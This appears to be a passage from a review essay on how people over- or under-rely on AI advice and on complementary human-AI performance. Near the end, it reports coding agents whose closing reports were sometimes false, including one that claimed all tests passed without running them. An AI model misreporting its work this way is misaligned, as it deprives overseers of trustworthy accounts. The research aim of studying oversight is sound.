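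Other evidence on disclaimers is discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues' 2026 review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids it covered. In one experiment they describe, medical students saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it did not change how the students responded to diagnostic advice. People may also stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge, but the four questions in their experiment were too few to show this.

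Confidence did little to help people notice their mistakes. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they decided correctly, and the difference was significant within the highlighting group. Only people who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when they accepted a harmful suggestion than when they accepted a helpful one.

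### Aids that respond to the user's trust

All these aids treat users alike, although some users accept too much advice and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked participants after every problem to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and used the rating to decide what to show them next. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice and then learning the correct answer. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. The AI was simulated and, in the main version, was right 71% of the time.

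Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures show a link between trust and reliance but don't measure the effect of any aid. The researchers did not assign trust at random, and a doctor who felt unsure of a case might both trust the AI more and be easier to mislead.

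To test whether an assistant could correct for this, the researchers showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer when a participant's trust was 4 or below. When trust was above 8, they showed reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both in advance. Each group had either 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

At moments of high trust, the reasons against the answer reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates also fell, by 19% to 36%, so people were not just rejecting more answers. At moments of low trust, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Both kinds of explanation made final decisions more accurate. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

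Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays, but only on the science questions. A ten-second pause before the final decision helped when trust was high, which extends the 2021 cognitive forcing result. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

The researchers repeated the test of explanations with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. At high trust, people who got the adapted explanations accepted 42.4% of the model's errors, compared with 56.4% for people who got none. At low trust, people who got the explanations rejected 44.4% of its right answers, compared with 65.1% for those who didn't. Each group had only 30 people. The comparison also covers only moments of high or low trust, and the explanations may have changed who reached those moments, so the groups being compared may not have been quite alike.

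Srinivasan and Thomason's participants reported their trust after every answer and got immediate feedback, an advantage that ordinary assistants lack. When the researchers instead estimated trust from the course of the interaction, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust and was poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust. An assistant that misjudged a user's trust could give a sceptic more reasons for doubt, or reassure someone who already accepts everything.

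### Better judgment or more caution

A simple measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong is the share of right advice they follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, the difference was 10 points without an aid, 14 with highlighting, 21 with the implicit answer and 27 with the disclaimer. On the estimates, by the halfway measure, it was 19 points without an aid, 22 with highlighting, zero with the implicit answer and 21 with the disclaimer.

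Coloured marks helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the search experiments. Links to sources also help, as do expressions of doubt when people can look things up. A disclaimer may also help with logic questions, but it has not been shown to help elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues report promising results for more specific warnings that describe where a particular AI tends to fail. In experiments across three domains, these warnings helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately.

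In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting mostly made people cautious, and on the estimates the implicit answer also made them less discerning. Cognitive forcing improved discrimination when people chose which ingredient to remove, but its effect on the whole decision looks more like added caution. Adapting to trust differs from both because the explanations it adds depend on the user's trust, not on whether the particular answer is right. It makes trusting people more careful and sceptical people less so, which can reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

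Much of the difference seems to come from whether people can check an answer they doubt. In the medical experiment they could search the web, and in the vehicle experiment they could ask again about a marked figure. People guessing the number of jellybeans had only a photograph in which most of the beans were hidden. However, these experiments used different people and models, and no experiment has yet varied both the aid and the means of checking.

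An aid that only makes users more cautious can still be worthwhile. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with its user, and an aid has the same effect that highlighting had on the logic questions. The user would avoid about two harmful suggestions but lose about 13 helpful ones. The aid is worthwhile if accepting an error does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That may be true of a drug dose, or of an approval screen where an agent is about to delete files, but it is rarely true of a trivia question.

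## Experiments with clinicians, consultants and programmers

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or crowdworkers with little at stake. A radiologist reading a mammogram ought to be harder to mislead, because she has years of training, does the task for a living and knows that a mistake could harm a patient. Her expertise in the task could help her see that an output is wrong. She might also learn from experience with the AI where it tends to fail, though that experience might just make her readier to use it. Few experiments measure both expertise in the task and experience with the AI.

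### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a grade for each image, but the product did not exist. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists graded a mammogram correctly.

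| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers graded more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced readers when the suggestion was wrong, and did no worse when it was right. But they still followed the suggestions a good deal. A reader who ignored them would have scored about the same whether the suggestions were right or wrong, unless the 12 images with wrong suggestions happened to be harder.

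The radiologists never graded the images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made alone. It may also exaggerate overreliance, because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and Jones and colleagues found that people were more willing to follow an adviser's error when the adviser had a good record.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

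Without AI, the very experienced readers were no better than the inexperienced ones at calling these scans unremarkable, but the AI's false alarms swayed them less. This looks more like lower reliance on the AI than greater skill at reading scans, though only their response to correct markings could confirm that. The evidence is also weak, since the 30 readings per group probably came from three people reading ten scans each.

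A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. These findings do not separate the effect of seniority from that of experience with AI. Senior radiologists have had more time to be let down by older detection software, as one of them told the researchers in a mammography pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*. The study therefore recorded experience with AI tools separately from experience reading mammograms. Senior readers may resist wrong suggestions out of general distrust rather than because they catch the errors.

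### Physicians and flawed chatbot advice

A course on AI might protect physicians from overreliance where clinical training does not. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the 2025 randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

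About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because every participant had taken it. The trial also compared flawed advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore come from good advice helping one group rather than errors harming the other.

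*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

Seeing a model's reasoning does not seem to protect physicians from its biased responses either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed blood disorders from real admission records, then answered again after seeing a language model's response and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

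That outcome combines physicians who kept a mediocre first answer because the model gave them nothing useful with physicians who dropped a good answer for a bad one, and only the second group overrelied. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. The odds ratio for the second answer was about 46, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so the direction is credible but the size is largely unknown. The physicians were also more likely to rate biased responses neutrally or negatively, so many of them seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

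*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence comes from static text or structured tasks, not from consultations in which the physician is still gathering information. Physicians seeing patients can ask another question or order a test, which gives them more ways to discover an error, but they also have less time and more distractions. Experiments with written cases could therefore overstate or understate overreliance in a clinic.

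### Consultants and a case built to mislead

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The AI was the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe product, a task GPT-4 was good at helping with. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 err.

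Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that such a case was hard to find because the AI was surprisingly capable, so the team had to exploit its blind spots to get an answer that was wrong but convincing. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. A careful reader could find details in the notes that changed how the numbers should be read. GPT-4, given the instructions and all the material, would reach the wrong conclusion.

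The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training, consisting of videos and documents, in how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

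Accuracy averaged 19 percentage points lower in the two AI groups than in the group without AI. The paper's abstract calls this "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%. The researchers recorded whether each recommendation was right, not whether it matched GPT-4's, so these figures don't give an overreliance rate. If GPT-4 never turned a wrong answer into a right one, then among consultants who would have solved the case without it, it misled about one in six of those without training and more than one in four of those with training.

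The trained consultants finished the misleading case fastest and did worst on it, though the difference in performance between them and the untrained AI group was significant only at the 10% level. On the shoe tasks, the same training slightly improved the quality of the work, from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10. Training that raises performance where the AI is good and lowers it where the AI is bad probably makes people use the AI more readily without helping them judge when to. This training did not focus on the AI's errors, so the result is weak evidence about training that does.

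The consultants had professional reasons to be careful. The bottom 5% lost a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, and supervisors were told who was in the top 20%. The firm uses this kind of task to select its staff, and 84.5% of the consultants could do it without GPT-4. Many still got it wrong when they had GPT-4 available.

Consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right. This estimate covers all three groups, including the one without AI, so it shows that longer-serving consultants were better at the case but not whether they were less likely to be misled by GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked about earlier use of ChatGPT and familiarity with language models. Adjusting for these answers barely changed the estimated harm, so differences between the groups in prior AI experience don't explain it. The adjustment doesn't show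 whether frequent users were misled less often than newcomers.

The coherence ratings came from graders who did not know the right answer. They found recommendations written with GPT-4 clearer and more persuasive, even among recommendations that were wrong. A manager reviewing the work would therefore have had less reason to check a bad recommendation from a consultant who had used AI.

These findings come from one case and one model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that a new model can bring a task within AI's abilities, and a current model might well solve this one. The experiment is better evidence of what skilled people do when a usually helpful AI fails than of which tasks AI fails at.

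### Programmers and insecure code

A program can work perfectly and still have a security hole that the programmer won't notice by running it, unless she knows to look for it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly university students, five programming tasks involving security. Of these, 33 people, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of solutions that the researchers judged secure.

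| Task | With Codex | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

For the database task, Codex often built the command by pasting the user's input straight into it. The resulting code works, but it lets an attacker type in their own commands. Among people with Codex, 36% submitted code with this flaw, compared with 7% of people without Codex.

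The abstract's claim that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Only 14 people worked without Codex, so 21% of them is three people. When Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with Codex, but the result just missed significance (*p* = 0.056). The difference was not significant on any single task after they corrected for multiple tests. Codex still most likely made the code less secure, since security was worse with it on four of the five tasks.

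On every task, people with Codex also rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among them, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code. One participant wasn't sure whether a key had to be a prime number and decided, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

On the encryption task, people with security experience copied 9.2% of Codex's outputs, compared with 22.4% for the others. On the database task, they copied 6.7%, compared with 25.3%. There was little or no difference on the other three tasks. These rates don't distinguish secure outputs from insecure ones, so they don't show whether people with security experience were better at spotting Codex's errors. People who had taken a security class tended to write more secure solutions in the pooled analysis (*p* = 0.049), but that analysis included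 people who had no assistant.

The effect of skill with the assistant is harder to judge. Participants could change its "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its outputs are. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it submitted insecure code, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. The setting itself may have mattered, or people comfortable enough to adjust it may have been better programmers.

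Perry and colleagues' participants were mostly students using a model that is now long outdated. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers with GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, running on GPT-4o. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and a different one without it. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. The researchers told the developers that security would be assessed.

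Copilot made the developers much more productive. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 produced working code with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For the encrypted connection, every developer forgot to check that the server's name matched its certificate, which would let an attacker pose as the server. Outdated or unspecified encryption standards appeared in 18 of 22 solutions with Copilot and 19 of 22 without.

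This result differs from Perry and colleagues'. The developers who kept Copilot's insecure code overrelied by the definition used here, because they accepted a wrong output, but they would probably have written insecure code anyway. Copilot may be no worse at writing secure code than the people using it. Because every solution failed, the experiment could hardly have shown that Copilot made security worse or that experts did better. Earlier studies that Mousavi and colleagues summarize also have mixed results. One with 58 students found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs with Codex, and one with 25 people found that Copilot improved security only on complex problems.

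In the survey, programming experience and earlier use of the same software library were associated with working code on the Gmail task, but frequent use of Copilot showed no significant benefit. No participant with any of these backgrounds wrote a fully secure solution.

Few developers realized that their code was insecure. With Copilot, one of 22 said so for the encrypted connection and two of 22 for the Gmail task. Without it, the numbers were three and five. The difference between the conditions was not significant, so little of the overconfidence can be attributed to Copilot.

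Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both rated their own knowledge of security highly. One told it to act as a security expert, but it still wrote code that trusted any server and corrected this only when the developer asked it to double-check. The researchers then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 developers' conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it neither fixed nor mentioned several of the security holes. Asking for a review takes little effort and is worth doing, but the code may still be unsafe even if the reply reports no problems. This matters even more to programmers who supervise coding agents and write little of the code themselves.

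## When a person with an AI outperforms either alone

In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, Copilot clearly helped developers produce working code. But comparing people with and without AI can't show whether people using the AI did better than the AI would have alone. Researchers must also test the AI by itself to find that out.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a person gets 60% of cases right alone, an AI gets 90%, and the two together get 80%. The AI has raised the person's accuracy by 20 points, but this is not complementary performance, because the person would have scored another 10 points by accepting every one of the AI's answers.

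### How many errors the person has to correct

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *s* be the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is right, and *r* the chance that it is right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the pair is then

$$J = a \times s + (1 - a) \times r$$

The pair beats the AI when *J* is greater than *a*, which rearranges to

$$(1 - a) \times r > a \times (1 - s)$$

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which she replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. For the pair to outperform either alone, the left side must be larger than the right, and *J* must also exceed her accuracy without the AI.

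A more accurate AI leaves the person fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that she could change to wrong ones. The table's middle column assumes that she changes 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones (*s* = 0.95), and the last column assumes that she corrects 20% of its errors (*r* = 0.20).

| AI's accuracy | Errors she must correct to break even | Right answers she can spoil and break even |
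|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 45% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 99% | Impossible | 0.2% |

If a person wrongly changes 5% of an AI's right answers, and the AI is right 80% of the time, she must correct more than 20% of its errors for the pair to outperform the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she must correct more than 95% of its errors. If it is right 99% of the time, she would spoil almost five right answers for every error it made, so the pair would do worse than the AI alone even if she corrected every error.

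In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so in the formula *s* is 0.927 and *r* is at most 0.202. At these rates, the pair can beat the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below about 73%.

Even that limit is too high, because people who reject a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. About a quarter did so across the three experiments. If the same share did so in the first experiment, *r* was about 0.15 and the limit falls to about 67%. These figures are only an illustration, since they come from trick puzzles and from people who chose to open the chat. Both rates would probably change if the chatbot were right more or less often.

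The formula also implies that a pair gains the most over its stronger member when the person and the AI are equally accurate. This assumes that *s* and *r* stay fixed and that people follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Each extra point of AI accuracy then raises the pair's accuracy by less than a point. While the AI is weaker than the person, improving it widens the pair's margin over her, because her own score stays fixed. Once the AI is stronger, the margin shrinks, because the AI's own accuracy rises faster than the pair's. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. If they were paired with an equally accurate chatbot, the formula gives an accuracy of about 53%.

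### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

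On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues write at one point that the combinations did worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", which sounds as if they did worse than both, although on average they did better than the person alone.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

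They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. The comparison fits the researchers' explanation but can't prove it, because the tasks differ in more than people's skill. For example, the AI's errors about birds may be easier to check than its errors about reviews.

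The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when they had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which is the task in most experiments on overreliance. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

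Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work divides more naturally, because the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three experiments are far too few to be conclusive.

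Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. The update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
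|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The pattern holds with generative AI, but the figures don't show that generative AI has made the losses worse. The intervals overlap, and without eight unusual experiments the loss in the update shrinks to −0.20. The stricter comparison covers only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments with generative AI never measured the AI alone. The automated method adds some uncertainty too. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent, built on another company's model, checked another 30.

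In the update, pairs did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, but such gains can occur because the person follows a more accurate AI more often, rather than because they catch its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues ran many of these analyses without correcting for multiple comparisons, and present the results as ideas for future experiments.

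Researchers learn from the results whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone, but a user may not know this in advance. So when the two together do worse than the better one alone, it doesn't mean that every user chose badly.

### A positive result with matched partners

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues matched their AI's accuracy to people's to make room for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together outperform either alone. Earlier experiments had left almost no room for it because the AI was more accurate than people. In one of them, people alone identified 51.1% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. In another, people predicted incomes with 65% accuracy, the AI with 75%, and the pair with 73%. Explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone was still more accurate than the pair.

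When people and the AI had similar accuracy, the pairs outperformed both partners on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so they must have corrected at least 31% of the AI's errors.

A person and an AI with similar accuracy gain nothing from choosing between their answers if they fail on the same questions. Suppose one is right 84% of the time and the other 82%. If their errors are unrelated, at least one is right on about 97% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe could score that high. If the weaker one also fails on every question the stronger one gets wrong, nobody can beat 84% by choosing between their answers.

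The gains on the other two tasks fit this account. The AI answered many of the admission-test questions that people found hard, and using it raised accuracy by 20.1% relative to people working alone. On the book reviews, it offered less help where people struggled, and the gain was only 2.2%.

Other features of the experiment probably helped too, such as the feedback after each answer. On the reviews, participants earned an extra 50 cents for scoring above 90% and a dollar for scoring above 95%, so copying an AI with 84% accuracy would not earn the bonus. The experiment shows that complementary performance is possible under favourable conditions, but not how often an AI in ordinary use is as accurate as its user, because the researchers selected questions to make their accuracy match.

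### Averages can hide who gains

A group's average can pass both tests for complementary performance even if nobody in the group does. Suppose an AI is right 58% of the time. With its help, one person's accuracy improves from 40% to 50%, and another's stays at 80%. Their average rises from 60% to 65%, which also beats the AI. But the first person would have done better by copying the AI, and the second gained nothing from it.

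Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found something close to this. They asked 274 people to name the species of birds in 12 photographs, using reference pictures. Participants answered, saw an image classifier's suggestion, and answered again. The classifier was right on seven of the 12 photographs (58%). Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw highlighted parts of the image, similar example images, or both.

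On average, all four groups achieved complementary performance. Among people who saw only the suggestion, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 66.9%. The researchers then separated participants whose first answers were less accurate than the AI from those whose first answers were at least as accurate. The weaker participants improved in every group but did not become significantly more accurate than the AI. The stronger participants ended up more accurate than the AI in every group, but they improved on their own first answers only when they saw no explanation, and the evidence for that improvement was weak.

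This analysis probably understates what the stronger participants could gain. Someone who starts with 10 of 12 right has only two answers left to improve, and splitting the groups makes real gains harder to detect. Casolin and colleagues also chose this analysis after collecting the data. Still, an employer can't tell from a group's average gain which employees benefit from the AI, or whether a particular employee does better with it than the employee or the AI would alone.

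### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A pair that beats both partners may still fall far short of what it could achieve. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues measure this shortfall and divide it into two parts. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, and picks one of the two answers. The framework compares four scores:

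- The **baseline** is the score from always following the same partner, whichever is better on average.
- The **benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision-maker can expect from choosing case by case.
- The **restricted benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's score if she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The **observed score** is what the real person achieved.

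The gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The gap between the restricted benchmark and the observed score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the difference between the baseline and the benchmark.

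In an invented example, a person and an AI answer the same 100 two-option questions. They agree on 60, of which 50 are right. Of the other 40, the AI is right on 22 and the person on 18. Alone, the AI scores 72 and the person 68, so the baseline is 72. An ideal decision-maker who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would score 90.

Suppose the real person follows the AI in 24 of the 40 disagreements. The AI is right in 15 of those and wrong in nine. In the other 16 she keeps her own answer and is right in nine. She scores 74, which is higher than either she or the AI scores alone. If she had picked the best 24 cases in which to follow the AI, she would have scored 88. She loses two points by following it slightly too often and 14 by following it in the wrong cases.

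Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' admission-test data. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad. An aid that only made people more cautious would have recovered almost none of it, so designers would do better to help people judge the advice.

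The size of the remaining gap is less certain. The main analysis treats the ideal decision-maker as if she knew the outcome of each case in the data, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate. Their framework also requires the person's own answer to each question, but Bansal and colleagues' participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering.

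In an older experiment on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline because the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the people's answers. No explanation or warning could have made people with the AI perform much better than the AI alone.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

The framework also resolves an apparent contradiction. When a person does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, she would have done better to follow the AI every time, which suggests that she relied on it too little. Yet most of her mistakes may have come from accepting the AI's errors, which suggests that she relied on it too much.

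The two conclusions rest on different standards named by Fok and Weld. *Outcome-graded reliance*, the usual standard in these experiments, depends on whether the answer the person accepted or rejected was right. *Strategy-graded reliance*, which Fok and Weld prefer, depends on whether the person followed whichever partner, human or AI, was expected to do better.

A person's best strategy for working with an AI depends on what she knows. If she knows only how accurate she and the AI have been in the past, she will always rely on whichever has been more accurate, so the two together cannot outperform that one alone. Fok and Weld describe how to do better with more information. An experienced photographer lets the camera set the exposure but takes over in snow, where she knows it tends to fail. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and examine only the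 cases it doesn't flag.

The strategy standard is harder to apply because researchers must estimate how well each partner would do on each kind of case. To calculate an outcome-graded rate, they need only an answer key. The two standards also serve different purposes. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses its doctors accept needs the outcome-graded rate, even if every doctor acted sensibly.

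### When the AI is nearly always right

As models improve, a person who reviews every answer and overrides whenever she disagrees becomes more likely to make the results worse. The break-even figures assume that she keeps correcting the same share of errors, which may be optimistic. The errors a stronger model still makes may be harder to spot. A good record can also make people less vigilant, as it did among students who got feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong may therefore overstate how many errors people would correct when only one answer in a hundred is wrong.

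A person can improve on a highly accurate AI if the AI's errors cluster in cases the person can recognize. Suppose an AI gets 882 of 900 routine cases right and 68 of 100 unusual ones, for a total of 950 out of 1,000. A reviewer corrects 20% of the errors she sees and changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones. If she reviews everything, the pair gets about 913 cases right, well below the AI alone. If she reviews only the unusual cases, the pair gets about 953 right. This small gain depends on identifying the unusual cases beforehand.

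She can also be more selective about when she overrides the AI. If she rejects an answer only when she can prove it wrong, as with a maze path that runs through a wall, she will rarely replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When *s* is 1, correcting any errors is enough to beat the AI, however accurate it is. The case for a human check on a very strong model therefore depends largely on whether its errors can be proved, and less on whether the reviewer is as good at the task.

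Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in areas such as radiology and bail decisions, a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer who corrects 20% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers introduces about 25 errors for each one she corrects. Her review is worthwhile only if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about 25 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. That could be true if she corrects missed cancers and introduces unnecessary second scans, but not if both kinds of error lead to equally harmful treatment.

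When the law or professional ethics requires a person to make the decision, Vaccaro and colleagues consider it appropriate to compare a person using AI with a person working alone. By that standard, the average effect of AI is clearly positive.

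## Checking work that an agent has finished

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out steps such as searching websites, editing files or running code. Someone who gives an agent a task and comes back later has more to judge than someone reading a chatbot's answer. She gets a result and often an action trace, which is a record of the agent's steps. She can no longer prevent the result by blocking a proposed action. One wrong step can spoil the result even if the others are sound.

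A trace might let a developer prove that a result is wrong, but traces are long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions. If one of them was wrong and the developer inspected ten at random, there would be a 17% chance that the ten included it.

The agent's closing reports were much shorter. They contained a median of four claims and mentioned, on average, about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Any summary has to leave out most steps, but a reader can't find an error in a step that the report omits. Some reports were also false. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them.

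### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants had an agent work on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could read the agent's steps, look at its screenshots and take over the browser. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including ten of the 12 on the aquarium question. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. When the agent failed on the recipe task, it was usually because it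 did not scroll down to a relevant section. Such an omission is hard to find in a trace, because a trace lists only the steps the agent took.

These results are not overreliance rates. Participants could change the task along the way, and some noticed a flaw but considered the result good enough.

In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were right. The agent ran on GPT-4o. The researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and left the full trace available. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation design justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

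| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |
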